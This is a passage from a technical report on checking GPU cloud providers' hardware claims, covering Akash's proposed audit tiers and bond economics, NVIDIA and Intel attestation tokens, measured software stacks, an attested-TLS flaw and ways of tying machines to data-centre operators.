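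However, a provider can hash a false inventory, so the hash doesn't show that the inventory is accurate. Daily posts are also weak evidence of uptime, although the draft uses them that way, because they show only that the provider's software was working at one moment each day.

Auditors' statements would expire after 365 days at Level 3, 180 days at Level 2 and 90 days at the top two levels. Auditors would also need fresh approval from Akash's token holders, every 24 months if they can grant only Level 3 and every six months if they can grant Level 0. This is clearly better than a signature with no end date, but a Level 2 provider would still have up to half a year in which it could replace its cards, unless an auditor chose to check sooner.

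### Comparing auditors with one another

AEP-86 would end the rule that anyone can be an auditor. Token holders would vote on each candidate, and those approved would deposit a bond, from 1,000 AKT (Akash's token) for Level 3 to 100,000 AKT for Level 0.

The provider would still choose and pay the auditor, which gives auditors a reason to be generous. To counter this, the draft sets minimum fees, so that auditors don't compete by doing cheap, superficial audits. The system also holds each fee until the statement expires or otherwise ends normally. If two auditors place the same provider more than one level apart, the system cancels both statements, returns both fees to the provider and freezes both auditors' bonds. Token holders then decide who was right. If they don't decide within 90 days, the system releases the bonds but does not restore the statements.

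Comparing auditors' results works best when their mistakes are independent. Two auditors who run the same benchmark on the same borrowed hardware will agree even if both are wrong. Akash Network's *AEP-86 Implementation Guide* also acknowledges that one operator could control several addresses, and relies on the vote to establish that auditors are independent.

The rule may even discourage careful auditors. Suppose a provider holds Level 1 and a second auditor concludes that it deserves only Level 3. If the second auditor says so, they lose the fee and can't issue new statements until the dispute ends. An auditor who thinks the provider deserves no level can't trigger the comparison, because no statement exists for Level 4. They can only decline to sign, which leaves the first auditor's Level 1 in place.

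The draft says that an order naming two auditors requires statements from both, but its rules for matching bids and the code in the implementation guide accept a statement from either. AEP-9 already lets a customer require statements from all the named auditors, so the draft replacement could be weaker on this point.

### Whether performance can be faked

The draft assumes that the provider controls the machine that produces the inventory and that any single source of information on it may be false, so it combines several defences. Akash would sign the inventory program, which would depend as little as possible on other software on the machine. The program would read the same fact from several places, flag disagreements, and report signs that it was running inside a virtual machine. Auditors would run benchmarks, and hardware attestation would add another check where the chips support it.

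Each defence makes a false inventory harder to maintain. The draft relies most on benchmarks, which it calls "the ultimate backstop". A provider that claims eight A100s must deliver the performance of eight A100s, and "there is no way to fake this without actually having the hardware."

Passing a well-designed benchmark shows that a provider had access to enough computing capacity during the test, since it can't pass by editing a label. But the provider could have rented the machines just for the audit and supplied cheaper ones afterwards. At the median price in Sarı's catalogue, eight H200s cost about $37 an hour. The provider could also have relayed the work to hardware somewhere else. A benchmark therefore doesn't show that the capacity belongs to the provider, is in Sofia or will serve the next customer.

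The repeated tests at Level 1 help, particularly if auditors don't announce them, because a provider who has to borrow eight H200s every week at unpredictable times may find it easier to buy them. Testing machines that customers are already using gives an even better indication of what those customers get.

### Bonds and the chance of being caught

No check catches every false declaration, so AEP-86 adds a penalty. Providers at Level 2 and above would deposit a bond, and token holders could vote to take some or all of it if a provider misrepresented its resources.

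Whether a bond deters cheating depends on its size and on the chance of detection. Suppose that a provider gains g if nobody notices, and loses the bond B and gains nothing if caught. With a detection probability of p, the expected profit from cheating is (1 − p)g − pB. Cheating stops paying when

p ≥ g / (g + B)

If a provider supplies eight GPUs that are each worth $1 an hour less than the model it declared, it gains 8 × $1 × 24 × 30 = $5,760 over 30 days. With a bond of $20,000, the threshold is 5,760 / 25,760, or about 22%. A rather unreliable test could therefore be enough, provided that the provider is always penalized when caught.

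The result depends heavily on the inputs. The last two rows of the table below apply the bond rates in AEP-86 to an assumed machine with eight GPUs, 192 virtual processors, 2,048 gigabytes of memory and 30 terabytes of storage. Its bond is 1,068 AKT at Level 2 and 4,272 AKT at Level 0. The table values one AKT at $1 for simplicity.

| Case | Gain | Bond | Detection needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
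| $1 an hour per GPU, 30 days | $5,760 | $20,000 | 22% |
| The same for 180 days | $34,560 | $20,000 | 63% |
| H100s billed as H200s, 30 days | $4,000 | $20,000 | 17% |
| A100s billed as H200s, 30 days | $15,400 | $20,000 | 43% |
| $1 an hour per GPU, 30 days, Level 2 bond | $5,760 | $1,068 | 84% |
| $1 an hour per GPU, 30 days, Level 0 bond | $5,760 | $4,272 | 57% |

The 180-day case matters because a Level 2 statement lasts that long. A single check in that time would need a 63% chance of catching the substitution, while six independent monthly checks would need only about 15% each, which favors frequent, cheap tests.

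The proposed bonds look too small to deter this kind of fraud by themselves. For the Level 2 bond to be worth $20,000, one AKT would have to trade at almost $19. The bond's value also moves with the token, which in July 2026 was about 94% below its high, according to *Akash Runs Real AI Compute. AKT Can't Prove It Captures the Value* (Ali, 2026). Token holders could vote for higher rates, or the rules could set the bond in dollars.

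Another weakness of the bond formula is that it requires the same deposit for each GPU, whatever the model, so a provider can claim H200s instead of A100s without depositing more.

The calculation also assumes that a provider who is caught loses the whole bond and keeps none of the gain. AEP-86 requires a vote before any confiscation, and the penalty can be just a fraction of the bond. The confiscated tokens go to a community fund, not to the customer who overpaid. If the provider keeps the $5,760 even when caught, the threshold with a $20,000 bond rises from 22% to 29%. As drafted, the penalty applies to the amount still on deposit, and a withdrawal request reduces that amount immediately, although the tokens take 21 days to be returned. A provider who requested a withdrawal before the vote might therefore escape most of the penalty.

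Raising the bonds would cost honest providers money. If a test wrongly flags 1% of them and each one flagged loses a $20,000 bond, honest providers lose an average of $200 per test. That is a reason to keep requiring a human decision before any bond is confiscated, especially since so many incorrect declarations are unintentional.

### Whether Akash has adopted the tiers

Akash had not adopted AEP-86 by November 2026, although much of the code existed. Developers published a first test build on 4 June, according to NewReleases' *github akash-network/node v2.1.0-alpha.aep86.0* (2026). NewReleases also lists the system among the changes in an early version of the next major release, published a week later. *Core Engineering* (2026), a funding request from Akash's main developer, Overclock Labs, covers about 290 hours of work on the system at a cost of $43,914.

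The network's upgrades have not included AEP-86. The June upgrade, described in Akash Network's *Mainnet 18*, changed how providers can end leases and how the network obtains prices. The features listed for the next upgrade, scheduled for 6 November in Akash Network's *Network Upgrades*, don't include the tiers either. AEP-86 is also missing from Akash Network's *Akash Roadmap*. The existing audit remains the only way to get an official badge. Even after installation, the new rules would stay off until token holders voted to activate them.

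Akash Network's *Akash on Shared Security* describes a plan to stop running Akash's own blockchain and rely on another network's security. This may delay the tiers further, because the developers wrote the AEP-86 code for the current chain and may have to adapt it.

The delay matters more if Akash starts to pay automatic rewards. Akash Network's *Onchain Provider Incentives* (2024), another draft, proposes paying providers from a pool according to the type of infrastructure they supply, after verifying that they supplied it. Without reliable verification, these rewards would recreate the incentive behind the fake GPUs on io.net.

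In July 2026, Akash Network completed the work described in its *Hardware Verification using Trusted Execution*, an alternative to manual audits that checks the processor or GPU through hardware attestation. The stated reason for the work is that manual verification is hard to scale, especially once rewards are distributed without human involvement.

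## Hardware attestation of chips, firmware and software

Akash's alternative to manual audits uses evidence from the machine's own chips. For the declared machine in Sofia, this evidence could show that eight genuine NVIDIA GPUs are running NVIDIA's firmware. It would not cover vLLM or Llama 3.1 405B unless someone had set up the machine to record them too.

### The roles in a check

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the usual vocabulary for attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published it for information and not as a standard. The document defines roles and the messages between them but does not specify protocols.

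The attester is the machine being checked, and it produces evidence about itself. The verifier examines the evidence and sends a result to the relying party, who decides how to act on it. To judge the evidence, the verifier needs reference values, which are the hashes that known good versions of the components should produce. A reference value provider, typically the manufacturer, supplies them. The verifier also needs an endorser, again typically the manufacturer, to vouch that the device records and signs its evidence properly. A certificate for the device's key can serve as this endorsement.

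One company can have several roles. For an NVIDIA GPU, NVIDIA is the endorser and the reference value provider, and it often runs the verifier too.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways for a customer to get an attestation result. In the "passport model", the provider sends its evidence to a verifier, gets back a signed result and shows that to customers. In the "background-check model", the customer receives the raw evidence and forwards it to a verifier. The passport model is more convenient for a provider with many customers because it can show them all the same result. But the result describes the machine only as it was when it was checked, so each customer has to decide how old a result to accept.

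### How a machine records its own start-up

The Sofia machine would need a trusted execution environment (TEE) to support the full check. A TEE is a hardware-protected area designed to stop the machine's operator from reading or changing its contents. On cloud servers, this area usually holds a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. Intel's technology for this is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV).

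In attestation, a measurement is a hash of firmware, software or settings that the machine records as it starts. Birkholz and colleagues give an example with three layers. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system, before running it. The bootloader then hashes the kernel, the core of the operating system, before running that. The kernel could in turn measure an application. A malicious kernel can't prevent its own measurement, because the bootloader takes it before the kernel runs. Nothing measures the code in read-only memory, called the root of trust, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer's claims about it.

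A processor can store a long series of measurements in one small register. Whenever a new measurement *m* arrives, the processor replaces the old value *r* with

r′ = SHA-384(r ‖ m)

where SHA-384 is a hash function with a 48-byte result and ‖ means joining two strings. The final value depends on every measurement and on their order. Software can add further measurements, but it cannot set the register to a value of its choice, so a malicious program has no practical way to restore the value that an honest start-up would have produced. TDX has four registers of this kind for each virtual machine, plus a separate measurement of the virtual machine's initial contents.

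Measured start-up is different from secure boot, in which the machine refuses to run firmware without a valid signature. NVIDIA's recent GPUs have both. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the GPU runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA and that the hardware blocks changes to it until the next reset. Older NVIDIA cards also checked firmware signatures, but measured start-up arrived with Hopper, according to NVIDIA. Secure boot alone protects the machine, but a customer in another country needs the measurements because they can be sent to someone else.

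### One check, from nonce to token

If a customer rents the Sofia machine as a confidential virtual machine with all eight H200s attached, the GPU part of the check runs as follows.

1. The verifier or the customer's software generates a nonce, and software inside the virtual machine passes it to the GPU's driver.
2. The driver asks the GPU for its measurements using SPDM, an industry protocol for questioning hardware components. They cover the chip's fuse settings, the firmware stored on the card (the VBIOS) and more firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU at start-up.
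3. The GPU returns the measurements and the nonce in a signed report. The signature traces back to a private key that NVIDIA burned into the chip's fuses during manufacture. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), who examined the system from outside in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, found that only one security processor inside the GPU can access this key.
4. The verifier follows the chain of certificates from the GPU up to NVIDIA and asks an online service whether any of them has been revoked. This request has its own nonce, so nobody can substitute an old "good" answer.
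5. The verifier fetches two reference manifests, which are lists of reference values signed by NVIDIA. One is for the driver release and the other for the VBIOS. It checks their signatures and compares their values with the GPU's measurements.
6. The verifier issues a token, a short signed file containing the results.

The verifier is often the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which NVIDIA runs in the cloud. According to NVIDIA, the service returns one token for the whole request and one for each device. Anyone can check the tokens with a public key that NVIDIA publishes.

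Revocation matters a great deal for these chips. In a sample token from Intel (2026), whose Trust Authority service also verifies GPUs, the GPU's certificate expires on 31 December 9999, while the certificates for the two manifests expire in 2027. If someone extracts the key from a GPU with such a certificate, the certificate will effectively never expire, and a verifier that skips step 4 will keep accepting the stolen key.

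The nonce shows only that the signature is new. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the values in the report may be much older, since a machine can take measurements at start-up and sign them weeks later. The machine's state can also change just after it signs the report.

### What the fields in the token establish

NVIDIA's token has about thirty fields for each GPU. The table lists the main ones under shortened names and follows the definitions in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*.

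| Field | What it establishes |
| --- | --- |
| Nonce match | The GPU produced this report for this request |
| Report signature verified; certificate chain status | A key that NVIDIA certified, and has not revoked, signed the report |
| Firmware ID match | The firmware identity in the GPU's certificate agrees with the one in the report |
| hwmodel | The chip design, such as "GB100" |
| ueid | The identifier of the individual device |
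| Driver version; VBIOS version | Which releases the verifier should compare the GPU with |
| Manifest fetched; signature verified; version match | The verifier used a genuine NVIDIA manifest for those releases |
| measres | The GPU's measurements match the manifests |
| secboot; dbgstat | Whether secure boot is on, and whether debugging functions that could weaken the protection are on |
| Overall result | Every GPU in the request passed |

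For the Sofia declaration, the certificate fields are strong evidence that the chips are genuine, but which model they are is less certain. The hwmodel field contains the name of a chip design rather than a product, and NVIDIA uses the GH100 design for both the H100 and the H200, so a token with "GH100" in this field would fit either card. The VBIOS version should help distinguish them, since NVIDIA releases that firmware for particular boards, and the customer can also check the memory size. But someone who reads only hwmodel could miss the substitution of H100s for H200s, which was worth about $4,000 a month in the earlier example. An A100 would be easier to catch because its design is from the generation before Hopper.

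The overall result covers only the GPUs in the request. If a customer is paying for eight GPUs and the provider sends evidence from only three, the result is "true" as long as those three pass. The customer should therefore require eight entries with eight different device identifiers. Intel's service accepts up to eight GPUs per request, which is enough for this machine.

Some field definitions are out of date. NVIDIA defines its architecture check as true if the GPU is an Ampere or a Hopper, the generations of the A100 and the H100. In Intel's sample token, the same check is true for two chips from Blackwell, a newer generation. A customer who writes a policy from the definition alone might wrongly assume that "true" rules out Blackwell chips.

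The driver version is the easiest field to misread. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user describes loading a modified copy of NVIDIA's kernel driver, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system, and being surprised that the comparison with the manifest still passed. According to the reply, the GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it, and NVIDIA's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly." So a token with "580.95.05" in the driver field shows that the GPU is running the firmware from that release, but the kernel driver that loaded it could still have been modified.

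### Why the processor's evidence has to be tied to the GPU's

The altered driver would run on the server's main processor, so the evidence about it has to come from that processor. If the measured contents of the confidential virtual machine include the driver, altering the driver changes the processor's measurements.

Gu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's confidential mode requires a confidential virtual machine. The virtual machine holds the customer's code and data before they reach the GPU, and it can also configure the GPU, so an attacker who takes it over can undermine the GPU's protection without attacking the GPU. The operator could tap the connection between the virtual machine and the GPU, so the driver and the GPU agree on secret keys at start-up and encrypt the data they exchange.

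Valid reports from a processor and a GPU don't by themselves show that the two belong to the same machine. A provider could run a genuine confidential virtual machine on one server and get a genuine GPU report from another, while running the customer's work on A100s. The customer's nonce in both reports would show only that both machines had answered the same request.

Intel calls its joint check "composite attestation". A program in the virtual machine collects evidence from the processor and the GPU and sends it to Intel together. Intel verifies the processor's part and forwards the GPU's part to NVIDIA's service. It then puts NVIDIA's token inside its own, so the customer gets one signed result for both. Intel recommends this over checking the GPU alone, which it says is not a complete solution for confidential computing. The extra protection depends partly on the software in the virtual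 machine. If the processor's measurements identify a known image, and that image uses only GPUs it has checked, the customer has good reason to think the reports belong together.

Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, make this binding explicit in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, an IETF draft for Microsoft's Azure cloud. Their token has separate parts for the processor, the virtual machine and each GPU, and an optional field that records whether all the parts are provably bound to one another ("true", "false" or "unknown"). The draft doesn't prescribe how a verifier should determine this value. Under the draft, a customer should release secrets only if every component is trusted and bound. A running machine no longer meets this condition if a GPU is added, so the operator has to block the addition or attest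 everything again.

The token in the draft is an invented example, but it shows why a customer should read more than the overall status. That status is "affirming", the favourable verdict, yet the token also lists the processor's platform as "OutOfDate" and gives two Intel security advisories as reasons. In the GPU section, the verifier found no reference values for two groups of measurements, one of them for the chip's fuses. The example also names a Hopper design in its model field but a Blackwell design in its list of matched components. A customer who wants up-to-date processor firmware has to require it in their own policy, because "affirming" doesn't guarantee it.

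The draft also assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data directly over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. This would be a problem for the Sofia machine, because Llama 3.1 405B in BF16 needs at least six H200s, and GPUs that share a model constantly exchange intermediate results, normally over NVLink. NVIDIA supports confidential computing with encrypted NVLink across up to eight GPUs on its B200 and B300 boards. For several Hopper GPUs, Nertney and Mandakolathur list a different mode, "Protected PCIe". A customer needs to know which mode the machine uses, because a token that fits the draft's assumptions wouldn't cover traffic over NVLink.

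Even a complete composite check does not verify a provider's claim that a server has no other tenants. Confidential virtual machines are designed to protect a customer's data on a shared server, so an attestation can pass whether or not other customers are using the same machine.

### Switches and network cards

Data for large models also passes through the switches that connect GPUs and the network cards that connect servers. Some of these devices can now attest themselves. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the sixth-generation NVLink switch chip, the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network cards, and the BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors. They use SPDM, as the GPUs do.

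Evidence from switches can help check the number of GPUs. A GPU's token can list the identifiers of its links to switches, and NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* describes a matching list of GPU links in the switch's token. If the lists agree for all eight GPUs, the GPUs are probably wired together as one machine rather than spread across several. Both fields are optional, so a customer who wants this check has to make sure the tokens include them.

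### From a hash to a named program

A measurement is useful to a customer only after someone has linked the hash to a name, and the name to code that people have examined.

NVIDIA's signed manifest lists the hashes that belong to a particular firmware release, and the customer trusts NVIDIA about what that release contains. This works well for firmware because it comes from one maker in a small number of versions.

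A virtual machine's image is harder to check because each provider or customer can build their own. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* includes a sample entry for an image with Ubuntu, an NVIDIA driver and an inference engine. The image's hash must be registered as a reference value before anyone releases production keys to the machine. The sample also turns off remote login and administrator access, because an administrator who could log in after the check could start a different program.

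Registration is enough for a customer who built the image. Someone who buys access to a model is in a weaker position, because the seller built the image and the seller's hash shows only that the image hasn't changed since. Sellers can address this with reproducible builds. They publish the source code and exact build instructions, and anyone who follows them should get an identical file with an identical hash. This is difficult because compilers often insert the date or a folder name into their output, and a single different byte changes the hash. Once these differences are gone, an outsider can read the source code, build the image and compare its hash with the attested one.

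Most customers will never build an image themselves, but a public log lets them benefit from the few who do. The operator publishes each approved image in the log and can't quietly remove it later. The customer's software refuses any machine whose measurements are not in the log. The log cannot prevent an operator from approving a malicious image, but it leaves evidence that anyone can inspect later. Building a special image to spy on one customer also becomes risky, because that image would have to appear in the log too.

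Apple uses a transparency log like this for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too large for its phones and computers. According to Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, Apple publishes every production build to the log, and users' devices communicate only with servers whose attested measurements match a published build. Apple has also released a virtual research environment in which outsiders can test its claims. Users' devices check the servers automatically, which is probably the only way such checks could work for the general public.

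Apple's arrangement suits a company that, like Apple, designs the chips and writes both the server software and the software on the device that checks it. The log opens Apple's software to inspection, but users still have to trust Apple for the root of trust. A neocloud that rents out NVIDIA's GPUs in Intel's servers would have to get reference values from several companies before it could offer the same.

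### The inference engine and the weights

In an ordinary deployment, the virtual machine starts, downloads a container with vLLM and then loads the model's weights from storage. Measured start-up ends before the download, so the processor has recorded the virtual machine's firmware and operating system, but nothing has recorded vLLM or the model. Kostal and colleagues' token has fields for the operating system's name and version and for whether various debugging modes are on, but none for an inference engine or a model.

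A provider could therefore pass the composite check with eight real H200s and then serve Llama 3.1 405B at four-bit precision, or serve a smaller model. The cheating would happen entirely in software loaded after the last measurement.

The provider can extend the chain of measurements by putting the inference engine inside the measured image. Alternatively, the image can include a small program that hashes each container before starting it and adds the hash to one of the processor's registers. The same program can hash the weights. At an assumed speed of 2 gigabytes a second, hashing the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B would take just under seven minutes, an inconvenient but acceptable delay at start-up. Linux's dm-verity function checks each block of a disk against a tree of hashes when the machine reads it, so the machine has to measure only the top hash in advance.

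The settings need measuring as well. vLLM can convert weights as it loads them, so the correct engine and weights file can still give the wrong precision. The measured image must include the start-up command, or the small program must record it. The image must also prevent the operator from starting a second engine later and sending customers' requests to it.

Developers who keep their weights secret can also encrypt them and release the key only to a machine that passes attestation. Birkholz and colleagues give this as a typical use, and NVIDIA describes the same sequence for its GPUs. This protects the developer's property well, but it does little to help someone buying access to an open-weight model, since the provider already has the weights without needing a key.

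### The 2026 flaw in attested connections

A buyer of model access also has to know that the attested machine is the one answering their requests. Those requests travel over TLS, the protocol behind "https", which encrypts the connection and identifies the website. Attestation identifies the software on a machine. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that valid attestation evidence and a valid TLS identity are not enough if they belong to different endpoints.

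In July 2026, SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported that several systems had failed to make this connection properly. The research behind the report, by Sardar, at TU Dresden, and several colleagues, is summarised in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied designs in which the machine sends its evidence during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. Using ProVerif, a program that analyses security protocols mathematically, they tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection. With all seven, an attacker could get a client to accept evidence from one machine while connected to another. An earlier paper from the same line of research, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found a related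 weakness in Intel's method of combining attestation with TLS.

The attacks work without breaking a chip or forging a signature. Van Lare (2026) explains in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the evidence is sent before the key for the customer's data exists, so the evidence can't refer to that key. Van Lare's company, Anjuna, sells confidential-computing software, so it has an interest in defending the technology, but the researchers also assume that the hardware is sound. The researchers recommend attesting after the handshake, when the key exists. Van Lare prefers to attest the machine before any connection is made, give it a secret, and use that secret to set up the connection.

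According to SC Media UK, the flaw affected Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp, and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. The IETF draft that described one of the faulty designs was withdrawn by its authors in July. In September, Sardar and colleagues still considered Meta's and Edgeless Systems' implementations vulnerable, while another company, Privasys, had moved to attesting after the handshake. A customer should therefore ask a provider when the machine produces its evidence and what ties that evidence to the connection. The next section describes how relays can also defeat other kinds of check.

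### Which machines support it and what it costs

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support for confidential computing on the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations of GPUs, including the H100, H200, B200 and B300. The server also needs an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV. NVIDIA recommends SEV-SNP, a newer version of AMD's technology that also protects against tampering with memory. Verifiers may support fewer models than NVIDIA does. In June 2026, Intel listed only the H100 and the B200 as validated with its service, although parts of its software also covered the H200 and the B100.

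Even when a chip has a confidential mode, customers renting virtual machines can use it only if the provider turns it on and offers confidential virtual machines. Bare-metal customers can set it up themselves if the processor and firmware allow it.

The confidential mode slows the machine down, mainly because the processor and the GPU have to encrypt the data they send each other. NVIDIA says inference runs at "up to 98%" of normal performance, based on tests of one model, Qwen 3.5 with 397 billion parameters, on a B300 system running SGLang. The tests covered two input lengths and seven levels of load, from 4 to 256 requests at a time. Throughput fell by between 1.0% and 7.5% across the 14 combinations, with an average loss of about 3.9%. The average loss was 4.9% for short inputs and 2.8% for long ones. "Up to 98%" is therefore close to the best case, and 96% is a fairer figure for typical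 use.

NVIDIA also says it recorded the time until the first word of an answer, but it left this out of its published table. That delay could matter to chatbot users. Attestation itself adds no delay to each request, since it normally happens once, at start-up.

If the H200s in Sofia lost the same 3.9%, it would cost the customer about $1,000 a month at the median price, out of a bill of about $26,600. That is much less than the $15,400 a provider could gain by supplying A100s instead, and it is a reasonable price for a customer who has secrets to protect or a real suspicion of fraud. A customer who only wants to confirm the card's model might do better to attest the machine at the start of the rental and then switch confidential mode off, if the provider allows it, though the evidence would not cover the rest of the month.

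### Dependence on the makers' keys and services

Every step of the GPU check depends on NVIDIA. It makes the chip, installs and certifies the chip's key, publishes the reference values and reports revocation status. Its documentation labels using its own verification service "Most Secure". If that service is down, Intel's composite check returns an error and no token. Intel also offers a local verifier that doesn't call NVIDIA's service, but it still needs NVIDIA's manifests and revocation status.

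Outsiders can't fully check NVIDIA's part of the attestation. Gu and colleagues had to work out the design from patents, talks and intercepted messages, because most of the firmware is closed and NVIDIA has published few specifications. Anyone who obtained NVIDIA's certificate-signing keys could certify fake GPUs that exist only as software. NVIDIA does not support anyone else's attestation certificates for the security chips in some of its network equipment (NVIDIA, 2025), so customers cannot replace NVIDIA's keys on those chips with their own.

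Attestation can also depend on the cloud operator. *A Cloudy View on Trust Relationships of CVMs* found that major cloud operators keep control of critical parts of the software that customers are supposed to be able to verify, and that some intervene in the attestation process. This defeats much of the purpose of confidential computing, which is meant to work without trust in the operator. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI advises users to be cautious and wants providers to allow attestation of everything the customer has to trust. The next section covers physical attacks on the server, which are a further weakness.

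A large enough quantum computer could also break the signatures that some attestation relies on, by working out the private key from the public one. NVIDIA (2025) lists ECDSA signatures on the P-384 curve for its network devices, and the GPU's public key in Kostal and colleagues' sample token is of the same type. NIST, the American standards institute, has published newer signature standards designed to resist quantum computers, but P-384 is not one of them.

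If someone did break P-384, attestation would be slow to recover, because a key in a chip's fuses stays there for the life of the chip, while a website can replace its key in an afternoon. A sample certificate that runs to the year 9999 suggests that nobody planned to replace the chip's key. NVIDIA could perhaps use new firmware to give each GPU a second key of a safer type, but it would need some way to tell which new keys came from real GPUs. Normally the old key would show this, but it would no longer be good evidence, so the safest option might be to replace the chip.

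## Tying an attested machine to an operator and a place

Hardware attestation doesn't show where a chip is or who can open the server. If the Sofia machine passed every hardware check, its evidence would look the same whether it stood in a guarded data centre in Bulgaria or in a basement in another country.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) calls this the physical-access gap. It matters because Intel and AMD exclude active physical tampering from their TEEs' threat models, and researchers have obtained signing keys with equipment costing under $1,000. Anyone with such a key can sign convincing evidence for an unprotected machine.

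A company that rents directly from Google has little to worry about because it knows from its contract whose building the server is in, but its customers don't know this. Rezabek and colleagues give the example of a genomics firm that processes people's data in confidential virtual machines on a reputable cloud. The firm knows where the data goes, but those people have no cryptographic way to confirm it.

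The gap is widest in blockchain networks, where strangers run the machines without contracts. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 survey by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, looked at how these networks reacted to the key extractions. Every network that published a response either already had controls on who could join beyond requiring a valid attestation, or added some.

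Since the chip can't rule out tampering, somebody has to vouch for the people with physical access to it. Several methods can tie that assurance to a particular machine.

### Data Center Execution Assurance

Rezabek and colleagues, mostly at Flashbots, a blockchain company that runs services in TEEs, designed a protocol called Data Center Execution Assurance. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip on the server's circuit board that stores and signs start-up measurements. The TPM gives the verifier a second root of trust, because its certificate comes from the data-centre operator rather than Intel. Cloud servers also give each virtual machine a virtual TPM, a program that does the same job.

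On a bare-metal server, the protocol has four steps.

1. As the server starts, an Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology measures the hypervisor and the virtual TPM, and records the hashes in the physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while the physical TPM holds the approved hashes. The physical TPM signs a hash of the new public key, which links that key to the operator's certificate.
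3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the same public key into its own attestation report, which Intel's keys vouch for.
4. The verifier sends a nonce and gets back both the Intel report and a report from the virtual TPM. It checks both chains of certificates, confirms that the hash in the Intel report matches the key that signed the other one, and compares the start-up measurements that appear in both.

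The protocol is meant to stop a relay attack that Rezabek and colleagues call "mix-and-match". The attacker runs the customer's virtual machine on a server at home and forwards every TPM request to a rented server in a real data centre. Both reports are then genuine and contain the customer's nonce, so a verifier who checks them separately will accept them.

Comparing the measurements doesn't stop this attack by itself. Two servers with the same firmware and software produce identical values, as Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge, so an attacker could copy the rented server's software. The protocol therefore depends heavily on the key from step 2. The software in the data centre has to reject requests to use that key for a virtual machine elsewhere, and the verifier has to know that software well enough to be sure it does. This is presumably one reason Rezabek and colleagues want the hypervisor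 and the low-level firmware to be open source.

The protocol also has a simpler version for ordinary cloud rentals, in which the cloud provider runs the hypervisor and the virtual TPM. The verifier has to trust that the provider set them up properly, because no hardware seal enforces this.

Rezabek and colleagues prove mathematically that, if a verifier accepts the combined evidence, the virtual machine and the TPM are on the same physical platform. The proof holds even if an attacker controls all the host's software and every message. But it assumes that the operator doesn't tamper with its own servers, certifies only TPMs that are in its buildings, and clears a server's keys if that server leaves. It also assumes that nobody compromised the server before it arrived.

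The argument for trusting the operator is economic, because a cloud company caught tampering with its customers' servers would lose far more than it could gain. This is persuasive for Google but much weaker for a small, little-known host or someone who rents out eight cards through a marketplace, and those are the providers whose declarations most need checking.

The protocol's evidence about place also comes from the operator. Rezabek and colleagues note that a virtual TPM's certificates often contain the cloud region and zone. If the operator itself has lied about being in Sofia, the cryptography will faithfully deliver the lie. (Some tenants would rather keep the region private, so the virtual machine can do the comparison internally and release only a yes or no.)

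The prototype ran on Google Cloud's bare-metal servers with Intel TDX, and Rezabek and colleagues report that it added little time to ordinary attestation. Few other clouds could run it today. AMD's processors lack the registers for measurements taken after launch, and Arm's design has them but was not yet on sale in server chips. Providers also have to give customers access to the TPM. According to Flashbots' *Mind the Gap*, some providers may be reluctant because this adds work and can expose private details of their systems.

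### Google's host registry

A registry of machines requires much less of the provider. The evidence from an Intel TDX server comes with a certificate that contains a platform identifier, a number unique to that processor. An operator can publish the identifiers of its machines, and anyone who receives an attestation can look up the identifier in that list.

Google now publishes records for its TDX machines. Its *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes a tool that reads a machine's identifier from its attestation evidence and downloads the matching record from a public address. The sample record has two fields, the location ("us-central1") and the date Google last provisioned the server's attestation certificates (17 February 2026).

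A second check ties the evidence to one particular virtual machine. Google hashes the customer's project number, the zone and the virtual machine's number together, and puts the hash in a field of the signed report. The tool recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the report. Without this check, someone could present evidence from a different virtual machine in Google's cloud.

The registry closed a security gap. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, written before its author knew of any such check, pointed out that anyone could run Google's published virtual machine firmware on a server in a basement and get evidence just like Google's. That server would now fail the lookup because its processor isn't on Google's list.

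Flashbots has added the lookup to its own verification software, so its users can find out with a single web request whether a service is on a Google machine. The registry is still a provider's declaration about its own hardware. Only Google has checked the entry, users don't learn how, and an outsider would have no way to notice if Google's records were wrong. But the declaration is much better than a line on a web page, because it names an individual chip and others can't easily use it for their own machines.

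Microsoft and Amazon sign a statement instead of publishing a list. According to the same Ritual survey, Microsoft certifies a key in the virtual TPM of an Azure machine, which shows that the machine is in Azure. Amazon signs the whole attestation for its Nitro enclaves, so a verifier has to follow only one certificate chain. The survey describes this as the cleanest of the three arrangements, but adds that Nitro does not protect against an Amazon insider with physical access.

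### The Proof of Cloud Alliance

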